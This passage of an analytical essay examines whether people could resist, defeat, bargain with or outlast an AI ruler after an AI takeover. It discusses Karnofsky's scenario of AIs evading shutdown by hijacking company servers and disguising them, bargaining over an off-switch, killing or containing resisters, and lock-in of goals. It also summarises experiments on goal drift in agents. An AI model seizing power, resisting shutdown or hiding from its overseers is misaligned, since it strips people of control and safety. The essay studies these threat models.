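| Chip factories and power stations | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Farmland | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Mountain district | 0.2 | 1 | No |

People could therefore outlast the AI in the mountains but not in the factory towns. The benefits of holding a place could also change while the AI's final goal stayed the same. If it built enough power stations in an empty desert, it would have less use for the cities, much as Vietnam came to matter less to the United States during the war. But fear of a rival would give the AI a reason to stay in even the poorest district, because a few good engineers working freely there might be dangerous. An AI that wanted control for its own sake would have less reason to give up any district, though it would still have to choose where to send its machines.

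The ruler might also be more than one AI. Goldstein's analysis allows for one very powerful system, a swarm of identical ones, or a union of different ones. Identical copies with the same goal have no obvious reason to quarrel over whether to stay, though they might disagree about how the war was going. AIs with different goals could easily argue about which of them should bear the burden of the war, which is close to what Mack expected within a dictatorship's elite.

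Goldstein would encourage such differences. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members cannot coordinate. He reasons that AIs with many different designs might have the same trouble. However, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make binding commitments to one another that humans cannot. They might then agree in advance how to divide the burdens of an occupation and never quarrel over them. The rulers might therefore split, but a resistance movement would be rash to count on it.

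An AI ruler would still be physically vulnerable, however strong its resolve. Chips wear out, long power lines are hard to guard, and a foreign state or a rival AI could arm the resistance. The AI could run short of electricity, as Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia ran short of soldiers.

If the AI lost its power supply or its factories, people would have defeated it, not outlasted it. This difference affects what a resistance should try to do. The FLN lost the Battle of Algiers but still gained from it because people in France were watching. Against an AI with no public to impress, an attack would help only if it damaged something the AI needed or if repairing the damage took more resources than the territory was worth.

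### Could people defeat it?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined if they worked together to do it. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and leaves aside whether AIs would want to do this.

His argument works if there are a great many AIs, even if they are no cleverer than people. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used to train it could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds (10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴), enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The report's central estimate of the calculations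 needed per second to run a copy was ten times higher, which would reduce the number to about 30 million.

The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers would grow. Karnofsky accepts that human attempts to unplug the AIs would make things harder for them, but he thinks they would find somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or break into a company's servers and make the servers appear to be still doing the company's work. From there they could build weapons or take over other people's.

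This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software is harmless because it has no body. The number of copies is a weaker measure of military strength, since 300 million remote workers would need robots or human helpers to hold a street. Karnofsky answers the idea of a balance of power between AIs by comparing the total resources of AIs with those of humans, but that comparison is relevant only if the AIs cooperate. He says little about why they would, beyond suggesting that similar training might give them similar goals.

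Even if he is right about the war, governing afterwards is a different task, as the Americans found in Iraq. Sullivan's distinction between force and compliance matters more if an AI ruler needs people to do things for it. If it only has to keep them away from its factories, force may be enough.

Karnofsky's argument therefore matters most for an AI that no longer depends on human workers and has secured its own computers. People could not cut off its supplies or switch it off, so bargaining would be their main remaining hope.

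### Could people bargain with it?

Goldstein analyses a possible war between humans and AIs with the bargaining model, which political scientists use to explain why countries fight when a deal would leave both better off. Two sides dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it can expect p(1 − d) from war, and the humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even chances and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side can expect 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so they can bargain over the 0.2 that war would destroy.

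Goldstein expects humans and AIs to have unusual trouble reaching such a deal. They may disagree about who would win a war. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and the humans put it at 50, the AI will want at least 0.64 of what is at stake and the humans at least 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole. Countries can count each other's tanks and study past wars, but humans and AIs have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to turn an AI's test score into a chance of victory.

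The balance of power may also shift. If people expect the AI to become much stronger, they have little reason to trust its promises and may prefer to fight while they still can. Goldstein gives an off-switch as an example of something especially hard to bargain over. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, so there is no obvious compromise.

If war breaks out, the two sides may be unable to limit it. Human enemies often stop at conspicuous lines, which Schelling called focal points, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. It is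 hard to be that confident if only one side has cities and children, because the AI has no civilians whom people could offer to spare in return for their own.

These are serious obstacles, but they don't settle whether people could outlast an AI. Goldstein's model treats war as a lottery that somebody wins, so neither side can tire of fighting. He also leaves out competition between interest groups within each side, which is central to Mack's explanation. He covers only AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks models of strategy no more apply to far stronger systems than to people who step on ant-hills. An AI that already rules a country may well be more powerful than that.

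The bargaining model is more useful for showing what people might get from a ruler they cannot outlast. The AI that earns 2 a year from the territory and spends 1 on fighting would gain from any deal that ended the resistance and cost it less than 1 a year. For example, it might give up control of a district worth 0.5 a year. The resistance would have failed to drive the AI out, but it would have won a concession because fighting it was expensive. The Boers got self-government on somewhat similar terms after losing a war.

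It would be hard to make the AI keep its word. Once the resisters had handed in their weapons, a stronger AI could take the district back, and they would know this when they signed. They could keep some weapons, but then the AI would have less reason to trust them. Goldstein's proposals include a cap on AI capabilities, more trade between people and AIs, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. Most of these would have to be in place before an AI took power. People under its rule could hardly cap its capabilities, and trade would protect them only if they made something it wanted.

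### Would it leave resisters alive?

An occupied people can outlast a ruler only if the ruler is unwilling or unable to kill too many of them. Human rulers have usually needed the people they ruled for work and taxes, or worried about opinion at home and abroad. Those reasons did not always restrain them, as Italy's camps in Cyrenaica show. An AI that needed no workers and answered to no public would have fewer reasons to hold back.

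The patience that makes an AI hard to outlast could also make it more dangerous. Suppose that it loses 1 a year to the resistance, and that it could wipe the resistance out by accepting a one-off loss of 100. A government that looks ten years ahead would avoid losing only 10, so it would not think this worth doing. An AI that looks a thousand years ahead would avoid losing 1,000. The resisters would have to raise the AI's losses above 2 a year to make it leave, but if they only reached 1.5, they would increase the losses it could avoid by destroying them by half.

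An AI could also end resistance without killing people, and that might take fewer resources. It could fence off a district and watch the border, although Israel's experience around Gaza shows how that can fail. It could also buy people off. Mass killing might drive people who had already submitted to fight, as moderate government brutality does in Zhukov's model. Resisters who did the AI almost no harm might survive because it had no reason to act against them.

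The answer depends largely on why the AI wants control. If its developers had trained it to look after people, and it had concluded that ruling them was the best way to do so, killing them would defeat its purpose. Such a ruler might be even harder to remove, because it would see people's welfare as a reason to stay. If its goal had nothing to do with people, they could rely only on being useful, harmless or too much trouble to kill.

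### Would its interest last?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a goal for millions of years or longer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI could store an exact description of its goal in many places, correct copying errors and check each new version of itself against the original. If it also had enough power to deal with outside threats, little might stop it from keeping that goal.

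They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it, and an AI would first need a goal definite enough to copy. Human rulers could use the same method. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups suggests that a coup's leaders might rule indefinitely through AI systems that preserved and pursued their goals. Karnofsky relies on a similar idea in a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important. He names the idea as one of the weakest parts of the series in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

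Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents stick to a goal, though on a much smaller scale. The agents are language models that can use software tools, and the researchers chose their goals, such as making a profit. None of these experiments shows that an AI has an interest in ruling anyone.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI agents manage a simulated share portfolio. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. All four models drifted from their instructions to some extent. When its instructions were emphatic, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

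Another part of the experiment is more relevant to an AI that takes control as a means to something else. The researchers told agents to pursue one goal for a time and then return to their main one. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents failed to switch back properly, for instance by keeping shares they should have sold. Arike and colleagues describe this as a possible early sign of an AI turning a means into an end. They also found evidence that agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the record, which is a less alarming explanation than a new desire.

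In the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the models they tested except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When the researchers replaced the goal partway through, the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old one. An AI ruler that handed its work to successors might pass on its mistakes as well as its goal, unless it checked those successors as carefully as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine.

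An agent can also drift from its instructions because it holds firmly to a value that conflicts with them. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents rules that favoured one value over another, and put comments in the code urging them to break the rules. The agents broke them more readily when the comments appealed to security or privacy. In one test, GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over security, and by the ninth of twelve tasks it was breaking that rule in all ten runs. The study covered only three models and three pairs of values, but it suggests that a value from training can be steadier than an instruction. If an AI ever had a lasting interest in control, that interest would more likely come from training than from an instruction.

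In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary when it repeats the same task. The varying errors did not reliably shrink in larger models, so the researchers expect AI failures to look more like unpredictable accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. An AI that behaved like this would make a poor permanent ruler, but it might also never manage to take power.

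Nobody can yet measure well whether an AI agent keeps to its goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no standard criterion for this. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable at the time.

Drift in an AI's goals would not necessarily help the people under its rule. When a human government tires of an occupation, the costs push it towards leaving. If an AI's goal changed through copying errors or misread records, nothing would push it that way. The AI might lose interest in ruling, but it might also come to value the territory more, or lose whatever reason it had for keeping people alive.
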